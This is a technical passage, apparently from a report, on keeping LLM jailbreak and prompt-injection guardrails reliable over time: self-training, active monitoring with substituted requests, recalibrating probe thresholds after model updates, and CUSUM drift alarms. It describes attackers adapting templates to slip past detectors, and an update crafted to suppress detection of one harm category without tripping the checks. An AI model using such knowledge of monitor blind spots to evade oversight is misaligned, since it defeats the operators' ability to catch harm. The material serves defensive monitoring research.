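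An operator who relies on self-training cannot use the detector's own labels to tell which row of the table applies, because those labels will agree with the detector either way. The operator needs labels from another source, such as a random sample that people review each month or a set of known attacks kept out of training.

### Testing a suspected jailbreak with other requests

Active monitoring, the second remedy, needs no training and works as an offline monitor. It relies on the fact that a general-purpose jailbreak works with many different requests. The check has three steps:

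1. An automated moderation service reads the model's answer, and the check continues only if the answer looks harmful. This keeps costs down, because the later steps are too expensive to run on every request.
2. A language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the request inside it. It did so correctly in 95% of cases.
3. The system puts ten other harmful requests into the template, one at a time, and sends each to a small model that normally refuses them. The ten requests cover ten kinds of harm. If the answers contain at least five different kinds, the system classifies the template as a jailbreak.

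Counting kinds of harm is more informative than counting harmful answers. With a long prompt, the small model may ignore the new request and answer the original one again. Ten such answers would all contain the same kind of harm, so the prompt would not count as a general-purpose jailbreak.

At a false-positive rate of 1%, active monitoring missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful answer and 18.5% of all jailbreak attempts, many of which had failed or contained only a mild request. The self-trained detector missed only 0.2% at the same false-positive rate, so active monitoring was clearly worse on familiar attacks.

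Active monitoring did much better than the self-trained detector on unfamiliar attacks. Piet and colleagues tested both on two automated attack methods that were absent from their data. Of the prompts that produced harmful answers, active monitoring caught 51% for one method and 79% for the other, while the self-trained detector caught 10% and 14%. Active monitoring also flagged about three-quarters of the successful jailbreaks that the detector had missed in the main data.

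Using both methods automatically raised the detection rate only from 99.8% to 99.9%, and it raised the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.1%. The researchers suggest using active monitoring to find new attacks for analysts, who could then add examples to the detector's training data. False alarms limit this approach. Some came from harmful requests that the model answered without any jailbreak, and others came from innocent texts containing words such as "wound". At a rate of 1%, a large service would get too many false alarms for analysts to read one by one. Grouping the flags by template might help, since the second step already extracts the template.

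### How far these results apply to current guardrails

The study covers single-message jailbreaks from 2023 that people wrote by hand and that work with many requests. Attacks spread over several messages, or written for one particular purpose, may change at a different rate. Because the harmful requests were assigned at random, the data can show changes in how people word jailbreaks but hardly any in what they ask for.

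The most favourable assumption is probably that attackers don't know about the detector. An attacker who sees that the guardrail has blocked a template will change it until it passes, and self-training would then teach the next detector that the successful version is benign. Malware classifiers face attackers who adapt like this, and *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the Android work, reports that the classifiers may not perform consistently over time even with retraining. Self-training depends on the slow drift seen in 2023, which may not be typical.

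Several newer tests compare familiar with unfamiliar attacks, but without using dates. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), WildGuard-7B's accuracy fell from 87.1% on public test prompts to 41.5% on new ones, while another guardrail's fell by only 6.5 points. In *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a version of Meta's Llama Guard blocked 72% of plainly worded harmful prompts, but between 12% and 50% when three kinds of jailbreak were used. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, used real jailbreaks but chose when they entered the stream, and cautions that this is not a natural change over time. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) also uses artificial streams, built from collections of attacks. These tests measure how much worse a guardrail performs on unfamiliar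 attacks, but its rate of decay also depends on how soon such attacks make up a large part of its traffic, which the tests can't show.

Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, scored seven successive versions of a security company's production guardrail on six threats that surfaced between April and June 2026. Their results are a closer parallel to the 2023 data.

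### A table of guardrail versions and attack dates

A guardrail's monthly miss rate covers both new attacks and older ones still in circulation. If the rate rises after a retraining, the new guardrail may be failing on new attacks, or it may have lost the ability to recognise old ones, which machine-learning researchers call forgetting. An operator can tell which by testing every version of the guardrail on attacks grouped by the month they first appeared. This test design comes from *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (2017), which tests a model on every task after it learns each new one.

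In this invented example, each group contains 100 attacks, and each cell shows how many the guardrail missed. Each version's threshold is set to give the same false-positive rate, because otherwise a version that blocked more of everything would look better.

| Guardrail trained on data up to the end of | January attacks | February attacks | March attacks | April attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4 | 9 | 15 | 28 |
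| February | 5 | 3 | 11 | 27 |
| March | 16 | 4 | 4 | 25 |

Reading along a row shows decay, the drop in one version's performance on attacks newer than its training data. The January version misses 4 attacks from its own month, then 9, 15 and 28 from the next three months. Reading down a column shows how retraining changed the detection of one month's attacks. The January version misses 4 of the January attacks, the February version 5 and the March version 16, so the March version has lost some of the earlier versions' ability to detect them. The April column hardly changes (28, 27, 25), which suggests that the April attacks have little in common with those from previous months.

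The operator can put old examples back into the training data to help the guardrail catch the January attacks it now misses. The April attacks require new examples, and going back to an earlier version of the guardrail would not help with them.

An overall average would hide these differences between months. Across the 400 attacks, the February version misses 11.5% and the March version 12.3%, suggesting that retraining didn't help. The average also weights each month equally, although some months' attacks are more common than others in real traffic. If April attacks now make up 60% of attack traffic, March attacks 25%, February attacks 10% and January attacks 5%, the February version would miss 19.5% and the March version 17.2%, so the March version would be the better one to run despite its forgetting.

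Small differences between cells, such as 4 misses versus 5 out of 100, are weak evidence of a real change. With 4 misses, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 1.6% to 9.8%. The jump from 5 to 16 is stronger evidence. Even if the two versions missed entirely different attacks, a difference that large would arise by chance less than 3% of the time. This calculation assumes that the 100 attacks are independent. If they are copies of six templates, a single template could account for the jump, so the operator should count templates instead of prompts.

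To test a version on months it was trained on, the operator needs examples that were kept out of training. *Drift Happens* (2026), a study of how different types of models age, sets aside 30% of each period for this and tests on all the data from periods after the training data. With jailbreaks, the operator should set aside whole templates, since having copies of one template in both the training and test sets would bring back the problem of the random split.

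An attack that the guardrail misses may go unnoticed for months after its first use. If the operator dates it to the month it was discovered, the guardrail will seem to have worked well in earlier months and then failed suddenly. Searching stored traffic for earlier copies gives a better date, but only as far back as the operator has kept the text. If the limit is 30 days, the operator can still keep each attack template that analysts confirm, with the earliest date anyone saw it, and test every later version of the guardrail against it.

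## Checking the threshold after the underlying model is updated

A guardrail can start making more errors as soon as the operator replaces the main model, even if the guardrail and the attacks stay the same. Probes are the most exposed because they read the model's activations. If the new model's layers are the same size as the old one's, the old probe still runs and returns scores without a visible failure. But the new model may produce different activations for the same prompts, so the old threshold may flag a different share of them.

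### How a threshold fails while the ranking holds

Suppose a probe's scores on benign prompts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In general, with threshold *T*, mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the false-positive rate is:

*f* = 1 − Φ((*T* − *μ*) / *σ*)

Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*. A threshold of 2.33 flags the top 1% of benign prompts. If an update raises every benign score by 0.5, the threshold is 1.83 standard deviations above the new mean, and 3.4% of benign prompts reach it. If the standard deviation also grows by a fifth, the threshold is (2.33 − 0.5) / 1.2 = 1.52 standard deviations above the mean, and the false-positive rate is 6.4%. A service with a million benign prompts a day would go from 10,000 false alarms a day to 64,000.

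AUROC cannot reveal a shift like the first one, because it depends only on how often harmful items score above benign ones. Suppose the harmful scores have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and the update moves all scores, harmful and benign, by the same amount:

| Change in all scores | False-positive rate | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 75% | 0.983 |
| Up by 0.5 | 3.4% | 88% | 0.983 |
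| Down by 0.5 | 0.2% | 57% | 0.983 |

The downward shift is easier to overlook because false alarms nearly disappear, so users complain less even though the miss rate has risen from 25% to 43%.

Stricter thresholds lie further out in the tail of the distribution, so the same shift increases their false-positive rate by a larger factor. An upward shift of 0.5 multiplies the rate by 2.5 if the target was 5%, by 3.4 if it was 1% and by 4.8 if it was 0.1%.

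### Shire and Kim's test of 16 public updates

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how real model updates affect a fixed threshold. They trained linear probes to distinguish harmful from benign prompts in publicly available safety datasets, and set each threshold to flag at most 1% of a separate set of benign prompts. They then replaced the model with its successor without changing the probe or threshold. Because a 1% threshold depends on a handful of high-scoring prompts, they repeated the measurement 1,000 times, each with a different split of the benign prompts between setting the threshold and testing it.

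The study covers 16 updates in 18 test cells, because two updates were tested on both datasets. In the first phase, most updates turned a base model, which only continues text, into one that follows instructions. Updates in the second phase were mainly new versions or further training of models that already followed instructions.

False positives at least doubled in eight of the nine cells of the first phase and two of the nine in the second. In one other cell of the second phase they fell by more than half. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, yet AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 cells. Five of the updates show the range:

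| Update | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to instruction-following | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Llama 3 8B to 3.1 8B, base models | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Llama 3 8B to 3.1 8B, instruction-following | 2.3 | 77.3% → 83.9% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| OLMo 2 7B, a later training step | 1.05 | 82.9% → 83.7% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
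| Mistral 7B v0.1 to v0.2, instruction-following | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The 17.4 is an average of 1,000 ratios, so it is somewhat larger than 15.12 divided by 1.01. The first two rows use a different dataset from the other three, so their detection rates can't be compared with those in the other rows.

The last row is the most worrying because the guardrail's detection rate halved with the updated Mistral model, while false alarms fell to about a twentieth of their earlier level. In the ten cells where false positives at least doubled, detection rose, so the harm was to ordinary users, whose harmless prompts were flagged more often. Before the first Mistral update, a probe at a nearby layer flagged 5.3% of 250 harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous. After the update, it flagged 48%.

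How much this matters depends on what the guardrail does with a flag. In a two-stage system like Anthropic's, a tripled false-positive rate at the first stage mostly adds computation. If the first-stage probe becomes too lenient, though, the attacks it misses never reach the second classifier.

Shire and Kim also fine-tuned one Mistral model themselves. Training it on safety data that excluded their test prompts moved the threshold more than training it on general instructions, with an average error 5.5 to 5.8 times as large on a logarithmic scale. The largest errors came after only 25 training steps, the shortest run they tried. They trained each version only once, but the result is a reason to check the threshold even after an update that seems small or was meant to improve safety.

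### How often to expect this in practice

The eight failures out of nine in the first phase probably overstate the risk for an operator, because few operators would put a base model into service behind a guardrail and later swap in the instruction-following version. The researchers also gave the first-phase models raw prompts, without the formatting that instruction-following models normally receive, and had no written rule for choosing those updates. They chose the second-phase updates by a rule fixed in advance, and those updates are closer to what a provider does in production. Three of the nine second-phase updates failed, which is still too many to ignore, but the sample is too small to give a useful failure rate.

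Some of the classifications are also borderline. In four of the ten cells where false positives doubled on average, the middle 95% of the 1,000 results included ratios below two. The researchers chose the limits of doubling and halving after seeing the first scores, although the Mistral results would stand out under any reasonable limit.

The same update can raise or lower a probe's false positives depending on how the probe reads the prompt. The main results use activations averaged over the user's words. When the researchers instead used the activation at the end of the formatted prompt, false positives did not double in any of the nine second-phase cells, and they at least halved in three. For the instruction-following Llama update in the table, the ratio was 2.3 with the averaged activations and just under 0.5 with the final one, with the probe at the same layer. An operator therefore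 cannot assume that an update's published effect on one probe will hold for a different probe.

The study is a preprint that covers open models with up to 9 billion parameters and one main type of guardrail. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network gave similar results, and false positives at least doubled in seven of the nine first-phase cells. The study assumes that companies keep using old probes and thresholds with new models. A separate classifier that reads only the user's request would score that request the same before and after the update.

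### Checks that need no new labels

After an update, an operator wants to know quickly whether the threshold still works. Shire and Kim compared several checks on 156 "layer cells" from the first phase, each a combination of update, dataset and layer. They counted a cell as damaged if its false-positive rate had at least doubled or had fallen by at least half. On average, about 103 of the 156 cells were damaged.

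One check, based on the criteria in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026), raises a flag if AUROC has dropped by at least 0.05 or is below 0.70 after the update. The operator can compute AUROC by running old labelled prompts through the new model.

The estimated-rate check uses only benign prompts that the operator has stored. The operator scores them on the old and new models and takes the mean and standard deviation each time. With subscript 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one, the check estimates how much the false-positive rate has changed:

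*G* = [1 − Φ((*T* − *μ*₁) / *σ*₁)] / [1 − Φ((*T* − *μ*₀) / *σ*₀)]

It raises a flag if *G* is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the example above, the shift with the wider spread gives *G* = 6.4% / 1% = 6.4, well over the upper limit of 2.

| Check | Damaged layer cells flagged | Undamaged layer cells cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated rate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count of stored prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
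| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detects any difference between two distributions by measuring the largest gap between their cumulative curves. It flagged the most damaged cells, but also nearly half of the undamaged ones, because scores can change a lot in the middle of the distribution without changing how many reach the threshold. Comparing the two models' activations directly is no more reliable. When the base model was updated from Llama 3 to 3.1, false positives tripled even though a standard similarity measure, on which 1 means identical, stayed at or above 0.993 at every layer.

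The estimated-rate check and the direct count performed about equally well but have different weaknesses. With 1,000 stored prompts and a 1% target, the count depends on about ten prompts, while the estimate uses the mean and standard deviation of all 1,000 scores. But the estimate assumes a normal distribution, and in eight of the nine first-phase cells the benign scores had a longer upper tail than a normal distribution would. When the researchers artificially moved all scores up or down, the estimated-rate check cleared only 56.8% of the undamaged cases. Most of its false alarms came from downward shifts, where the direct count raised fewer. Both checks use the same scores, so the operator can run both with almost no extra work.

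About two-thirds of the layer cells in this test were damaged, so any alarm was likely to be right. If only one update in ten damaged the threshold, then out of every hundred updates the estimated-rate check would flag about 9 of the 10 damaging ones and about 9 of the 90 harmless ones, so about half of its alarms would be false. That is tolerable here because the response to an alarm is to score more benign prompts.

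Neither check can detect a change that affects only harmful prompts, because both use only benign ones. Shire and Kim showed that someone who controls an update could deliberately reduce detection of one category of harm without setting off the estimated-rate check or the AUROC rule. The attack worked for one of three categories, in three of five training runs. Testing on a small private set of labelled harmful prompts, with 47 to 99 per category, revealed it in all three runs. They designed that test after seeing the attack, and nobody has tried to evade it.

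### Re-setting the threshold on benign prompts

If the false-positive rate has moved, the operator can usually keep the probe and change only the threshold:

1. Take a stored set of trusted benign prompts that played no part in training the probe. The operator needs the prompts themselves, because their old scores say nothing about the new model.
2. Run them through the new model with the formatting and system instructions used in production, and score the activations with the unchanged probe.
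3. Count how many reach the old threshold. This gives the current false-positive rate.
4. Sort the new scores and choose the lowest one that no more than 1% of the prompts reach. With 1,000 prompts and no ties, this is the tenth-highest score.
5. Check the new threshold on other benign prompts, and measure the detection rate on labelled harmful ones.
6. Release the new threshold together with the new model, and record both versions in the log.

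In the nine first-phase cells, this procedure brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. A fresh set of benign prompts from the same source did about as well.

Re-setting the threshold does not guarantee the old detection rate. In the worst Mistral case, the old threshold caught 79.1% of harmful prompts after the update because it was flagging a large share of all prompts. Re-setting it reduced detection to 35.1%, slightly below the 39.6% from before the update. Detection stayed close to or above its earlier level in every other case except the second Mistral one. An operator who finds 35.1% too low has to accept more false positives or train a better probe.

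The number of benign prompts limits how precise the new threshold can be. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a planning rule. To estimate a false-positive rate *p* to within a relative margin *r*, with about 95% confidence, the operator needs:

*n* ≈ 4 / (*r*²*p*)

| Target false-positive rate | Prompts needed for ±50% | Prompts needed for ±25% |
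|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| 0.1% | 16,000 | 64,000 |
| 0.01% | 160,000 | 640,000 |

Shire and Kim used 1,000 prompts for the repair, which gives a margin of about 63% of the target rate when the target is 1%. An operator who runs the procedure once could therefore end up with a rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 1.6%. Shire and Kim's averages were close to the target because they repeated the procedure many times.

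The prompts also have to resemble the traffic the guarantee is meant to cover. Anthropic found that the same threshold can flag quite different shares of public conversations and production traffic. An operator allowed to keep user text for only 30 days could draw a new benign sample from the past month's traffic, if reviewers first screen out harmful requests. The operator must also protect the reference set from tampering, since anyone who can alter it can influence the threshold.

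Using unscreened live traffic instead is risky. One such method sets the new threshold to flag the same share of all requests as before the update. This works if the share of harmful requests stays the same. When Shire and Kim raised that share from 1% to 5% between the two samples, the method set the threshold too high, and detection fell to between 21% and 32%.

If an operator's customers set their own thresholds, every customer would have to change them after each update. Berlin, who works on AI security at Cisco, avoids this by converting raw scores to a fixed scale at each release. On that scale, 1% of benign items always score 0.3 or higher, and 0.1% score 0.5 or higher. A customer who blocks everything at or above 0.5 can then leave that setting alone. On held-out card-payment data, the actual false-positive rates were within a relative 2.3% of their targets, for targets from 10% down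 to 0.1%. The test used a single fraud detector and didn't include an update, and the method also needs representative benign data.

### When the ranking fails too

Re-setting the threshold helps only if the probe still separates harmful from benign prompts, and Duan found that it often doesn't after fine-tuning. Duan tested frozen probes for four purposes on two open models, in 2,520 combinations of model, purpose, update, layer and training sample. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in at most 3.3% of combinations for any type of quantisation. Fine-tuning lowered it that much in 43% to 54% of combinations. Probes for personal information were the most fragile, and probes that distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them were the most stable.

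These drops are much larger than Shire and Kim's. The two studies used different models, data and ways of reading the prompt, and nobody has established which difference explains the gap. Duan's results also include layers that an operator might not choose, while Shire and Kim's 18 main cells use the layer that performed best before the update. An operator should therefore measure both the ranking and the false-positive rate.

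Even a modest fall in AUROC can mean a serious loss of detection at a strict threshold. For Duan's harmful-request probes, AUROC fell by a median of 0.024, but detection at a 1% false-positive rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points. Resetting the threshold cannot recover that loss, because the comparison already allows for a new threshold that keeps the false-positive rate at 1%.

Duan repairs probes by realigning the activations. The operator runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, fits a linear map from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 combinations that needed it, by the fairly lenient standard of recovering at least half of the lost AUROC or bringing it back above 0.70. Shire and Kim tried two forms of realignment on 27 updates and fine-tunes, and measured the false-positive rate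 rather than AUROC. The rate was still wrong by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases with one form and in 13 with the other. An operator who realigns a probe therefore still has to check its threshold, and will often have to reset it.

Another approach is to build probes that depend less on one model's internal coordinates. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes each prompt by how its activations relate to those of a fixed set of anchor examples. Probes trained on these descriptions kept more of their performance after updates than standard probes did, and some worked on independently trained models. These probes occasionally failed even when the new model's activations still contained the information they needed.

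*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports that ordinary probes trained on base models kept similar accuracy on those models' successors in four model families. But the thresholds had to be recalibrated on each new dataset, and the probes performed poorly on benign prompts that sound harmful.

### The same failure when the traffic changes

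A threshold can also fail when the model stays the same but the guardrail receives a different kind of text. Biswas (2026, *Confidently Wrong*) set the thresholds of several prompt-injection detectors to flag 1% of ordinary benign prompts, then tested them on other kinds of text. One widely available detector, ProtectAI-v2, flagged 40% of benign emails and tables, and 46% of harmless prompts containing words typical of injections. Its AUROC on the emails and tables was below 0.5, worse than guessing, so no new threshold could have fixed this.

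A general-purpose language model used as a detector had the opposite problem. It usually scored documents containing hidden instructions to change the model's behaviour above benign documents (AUROC 0.909), but it missed 80.5% of these attacks at the threshold set on ordinary prompts. It flagged only about one of the 778 benign documents, while a 1% false-positive rate would have allowed about eight, so the operator could have lowered the threshold for documents and caught more attacks.

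These tests included only 150 attacks of this kind, but they suggest keeping a separate benign reference set for each kind of text the guardrail reads. If a model update also lets an assistant open email attachments or read the output of a new tool, a check on chat prompts alone could show a false-positive rate exactly on target while the guardrail is failing on the attachments or tool output.

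## Raising an alarm early without too many false alarms

An operator who replaces the main model knows the date of the change and can check the threshold that day. Attackers don't announce a new jailbreak, so the operator also needs an alarm that continuously monitors noisy measurements.

An alarm may detect a failure that is already well under way, or it may give early warning, soon enough for operators to act before most of the harm occurs. Suppose a hypothetical campaign produces 10, 40, 200, 500 and 250 successful attacks in five successive weeks, and a repair takes a week. An alarm at the end of week two allows a repair by the end of week three, which prevents 750 of the 1,000 attacks. An alarm at the end of week four prevents none, because the campaign is over by the time the repair is in place. Both alarms would count as successes if the only measure were the number of campaigns detected.

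Three measures describe how an alarm performs over time:

- Detection delay is the time from the change to the alarm.
- Lead time is the time from the alarm to the harm that the operator wants to prevent.
- The average time between false alarms is how long the alarm runs, on average, before it goes off although nothing has changed. Statisticians call it the average run length.

### Which signals lead and which lag

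A leading signal moves before most of the harm, and a lagging signal moves afterwards. Every signal can also move for innocent reasons.

| Signal | When it moves | Innocent causes |
|---|---|---|
| Bug reports and forum posts about a new jailbreak | Often before the attack reaches the service in volume | The jailbreak doesn't work, or works only on another company's model |
| Decisions on a fixed set of test prompts | As soon as the guardrail, model or policy changes, but never because of a new attack | A deliberate change of policy, or answers that vary from run to run |
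| Distribution of scores | The day the traffic or the model changes | A new customer, longer documents, another language |
| Flag rate | The day the traffic or the threshold changes | A news story that makes people curious about a dangerous subject |
| Appeals | Days or weeks after false alarms rise | An easier appeal form, or one large customer complaining in bulk |
| Audited misses | After the harm, once reviewers have labelled a sample | New reviewers, a revised policy, or a better offline monitor that finds more misses |

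How long before an incident a signal changes depends on the service. Operators can measure this lead time by reviewing past incidents and noting the date each signal first changed.

The flag rate is the easiest of these to collect, but it is a weak sign of attacks. In the example service, with 100 attacks and about 10,094 flags a day, doubling the attacks adds only 95 flags, which is within the ordinary daily variation of about 100 in either direction. Attacks that evade the guardrail add no flags. The rate may rise while attackers try variants and fall once they find one that works, so a fall can mean that a campaign has ended or has begun to succeed.

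Fixed test prompts have the opposite weakness, since they reveal changes in the system but not in the attackers. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language-model systems safely, proposes measuring the share of prompts whose outcome, such as an answer, a refusal or a handoff to a person, changes between two consecutive versions. If the outcome changes for 12 of 1,000 prompts, the share is 1.2%, and someone should read those 12 because some of the changes may be improvements. This measure misses answers that become more harmful but are still answers, so the paper pairs it with scoring of the content. It also recommends using a fresh set of prompts alongside the fixed one.

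Audited misses measure the harm most directly, but they arrive last and take the most work to collect. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of research and practice, finds the same trade-off across the field. Measuring performance requires labels. Changes in the data's distribution can be detected without labels, but they don't always mean that performance has fallen. An operator can use the early signals, which take less work to collect, to decide when to label more traffic, and use the audited misses to decide whether the guardrail has become worse.

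### Adding up small increases with CUSUM

Misses among confirmed attacks are few, so a single week's count says little. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954 for industrial inspection, adds up the evidence from successive weeks:

*S* = max(0, *S* + *x* − *k*)

Here *x* is this week's count and *k* is a reference value between the normal count and the count that would worry the operator. *S* rises when *x* is above *k* and falls when *x* is below it, but never drops below zero, so a long run of good weeks can't hide a later problem. The alarm goes off when *S* reaches a chosen level.

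Suppose reviewers confirm 500 attacks a week, counting both the attacks that the guardrail caught and those that other checks found. The guardrail normally misses 2 of them, and the operator wants to know if this rises to 5. For rare events, the best reference value is:

*k* = (5 − 2) / ln(5 / 2) = 3.27

*Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) describes a version that updates *S* after every item instead of every week. Its formula gives a *k* of 0.00655 per attack, or 3.28 per 500 attacks, which is almost the same as the weekly value. In weeks with more or fewer than 500 attacks, the operator can multiply the per-attack figure by the number of attacks to get *k*.

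With an alarm level of 5 and *S* starting at zero, five weeks might go like this:

| Week | Misses | Calculation | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 + 2 − 3.27 = −1.27, so zero | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 + 4 − 3.27 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.73 + 5 − 3.27 | 2.46 |
| 4 | 5 | 2.46 + 5 − 3.27 | 4.19 |
| 5 | 6 | 4.19 + 6 − 3.27 | 6.92 |

The alarm goes off in week five. A common alternative is to raise an alarm when one week's count is more than three standard deviations above normal. The standard deviation of a count that averages 2 is about √2, so the limit is 2 + 3 × 1.41 = 6.2. None of the five weeks reaches that limit, although four weeks in a row are at least double the normal count.

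CUSUM also gives a rough date for the change. *S* was last at zero in week one, so the rise probably began in week two, and analysts can start their search with that week's stored traffic.

CUSUM cannot account for misses that nobody finds. If a new attack fools both the guardrail and the offline monitor, it never enters the 500 confirmed attacks, and the count stays at 2. Slow labelling also delays alarms, so if reviewers take two weeks to label a sample, every alarm comes two weeks later.

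### Choosing the alarm level

A higher alarm level means fewer false alarms but a longer delay. If the weekly counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare independent events, one can calculate both averages:

| Rule | Average time between false alarms, at 2 misses a week | Average delay after a rise to 5 misses a week |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, alarm at 3 | about 90 weeks | 2.6 weeks |
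| CUSUM, alarm at 5 | about 550 weeks | 3.7 weeks |
| One week with 7 or more misses | about 220 weeks | 4.2 weeks |

With the alarm level at 5, CUSUM has a longer average time between false alarms and a shorter average delay than the one-week limit. Each further point on the alarm level multiplies the time between false alarms by about 2.5 and adds roughly half a week to the delay. *A Note on Efficient Performance Evaluation of the Cumulative Sum Chart* (2016) stresses that neither average is enough by itself. For example, an alarm that never goes off gives no false alarms but also detects nothing.

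The operator can start from the number of false alarms that the team can investigate. If each chart gives one false alarm in 550 weeks, an operator with separate charts for 20 categories of harm would get one about every 27 weeks. After setting a limit, the operator finds the alarm level by calculation or simulation, then checks whether the delay in detecting a real change is acceptable. If the delay is too long, the operator can shorten it by confirming more attacks each week.

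Small changes take much longer to detect than large ones. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026), which uses CUSUM to monitor companies that host language models, notes that the expected delay grows with the inverse square of the drop in accuracy. A drop half as large therefore takes about four times as long to detect.

These averages also depend on knowing the normal count. If the operator has seen 16 misses in eight weeks, the estimate is 2 a week, but the 95% interval runs from about 1.1 to 3.2. If the true average is 3, the chart with an alarm level of 5 goes off about every six months instead of every ten years. Misses from an attack campaign also aren't independent. One template copied six times can account for all of week five's count, so it is safer to count templates than misses.

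Thresholds tuned on one system may also fail on another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed alarm rules for long conversations on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. CUSUM detected 6 of 18 drifting conversations on Llama and 1 of 18 on Gemma. A simpler threshold on a different signal detected 11 on Llama and 16 on Gemma, but raised false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations without drift. An operator should set the threshold using data from quiet weeks on the system being monitored.

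### Why repeated significance tests raise false alarms

A team without a CUSUM chart might test each week whether the miss rate has risen, and raise an alarm whenever the p-value is below 0.05. If the miss rate hasn't risen, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one in a year of independent weekly tests is 1 − 0.95⁵² = 93%. If each test instead uses all the data collected so far, this chance grows more slowly because successive tests share most of their data, but it still rises well above 5%.

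Splitting the 5% among all the planned tests restores the guarantee but slows detection. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, show that such corrections are too cautious because they ignore the overlap between tests. They propose a test that lets the operator check the results after every new label.

Such tests can be understood as a bet. The operator starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets all of it each week that the average has risen from 2 misses to 5. The money is multiplied by the probability of that week's count if the average is 5, divided by its probability if the average is 2. For *x* misses, this ratio is 2.5ˣ × e⁻³. If the average is still 2, the bet is fair, so the expected amount stays at one unit and the chance that it ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20, however often the operator checks.

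With weekly counts of 2, 4, 5, 5 and 6, the money in the betting test goes to 0.31, 0.61, 2.9, 14 and 174. It passes 20 in week five, the same week CUSUM raises its alarm, and the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% over the whole life of the test.

With this guarantee, the test is slow to detect a change that comes late. After 20 quiet weeks with 2 misses each, so little money is left that it would take about 17 weeks at 5 misses each to reach 20 units. CUSUM avoids this delay by starting a new bet whenever the old one has fallen below one unit. However, the restarts remove the lifetime guarantee, so CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm. Restarts are usually the better choice for a guardrail that will run for years, while a sequential test without them suits a limited period, such as the first month after a release.

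Podkopaev and Ramdas also build in a tolerance, so that the test ignores harmless changes. They use old labels to calculate an upper bound *U* on the normal error rate, then calculate a lower bound *L* on the average error rate since monitoring began. They raise an alarm when *L* > *U* + *ε*, where *ε* is the increase the operator will accept. In one test, they applied various distortions to images of handwritten digits. Moving the digits was the only distortion that consistently harmed the classifier, though to a person it was arguably the mildest. The size of a change in the traffic is therefore a poor guide to how many more errors it will cause.

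### Monitoring with few labels or none

The Podkopaev and Ramdas test needs true labels, though they may arrive late. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of true labels needed by adding prediction-powered inference, which corrects many machine labels with a few human ones. The paper tests this method on a small language model answering exam-style questions, with one human label and 15 machine labels at each step. From step 200, the experiment included questions that the model could not answer. The average error rate since the start passed the permitted limit at step 280. The alarm went off at about step 500, compared with about step 530 using human labels alone.

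The gain is modest, and the alarm still came about 300 steps after the change. A better labelling model, GPT-4.1, helped more, with the average alarm at step 450. The researchers had also allowed a total false-alarm probability of 25%, and a stricter limit would have lengthened the delay. A guardrail's misses are much rarer than wrong exam answers, so one human label per step would reveal very little about them. Choosing which items to label therefore matters more, and *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli, 2026) develops a method for classifiers with very low error rates.

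Other methods monitor the text itself, without labels. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that can change what it bets on. At each step it compares earlier and recent texts, guesses what has changed, and bets that the next text will fit the guess. It settles the bet by comparing the next text with a fixed sample of older ones, and a sample of 30 was enough in the paper's tests. One version uses a language model to express the guess as a yes-or-no question, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the atmosphere.

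In that test, the share of reviews mentioning atmosphere rose from 52% to 88%, and the adaptive monitors detected this faster than those with a fixed measure. They also beat a fixed monitor set up to look for atmosphere, probably because that monitor's example sentences represented the subject badly. The method also detected a known model update in software that drafts doctors' notes. The hospital's staff found the yes-or-no questions useful because they described how the notes had changed.

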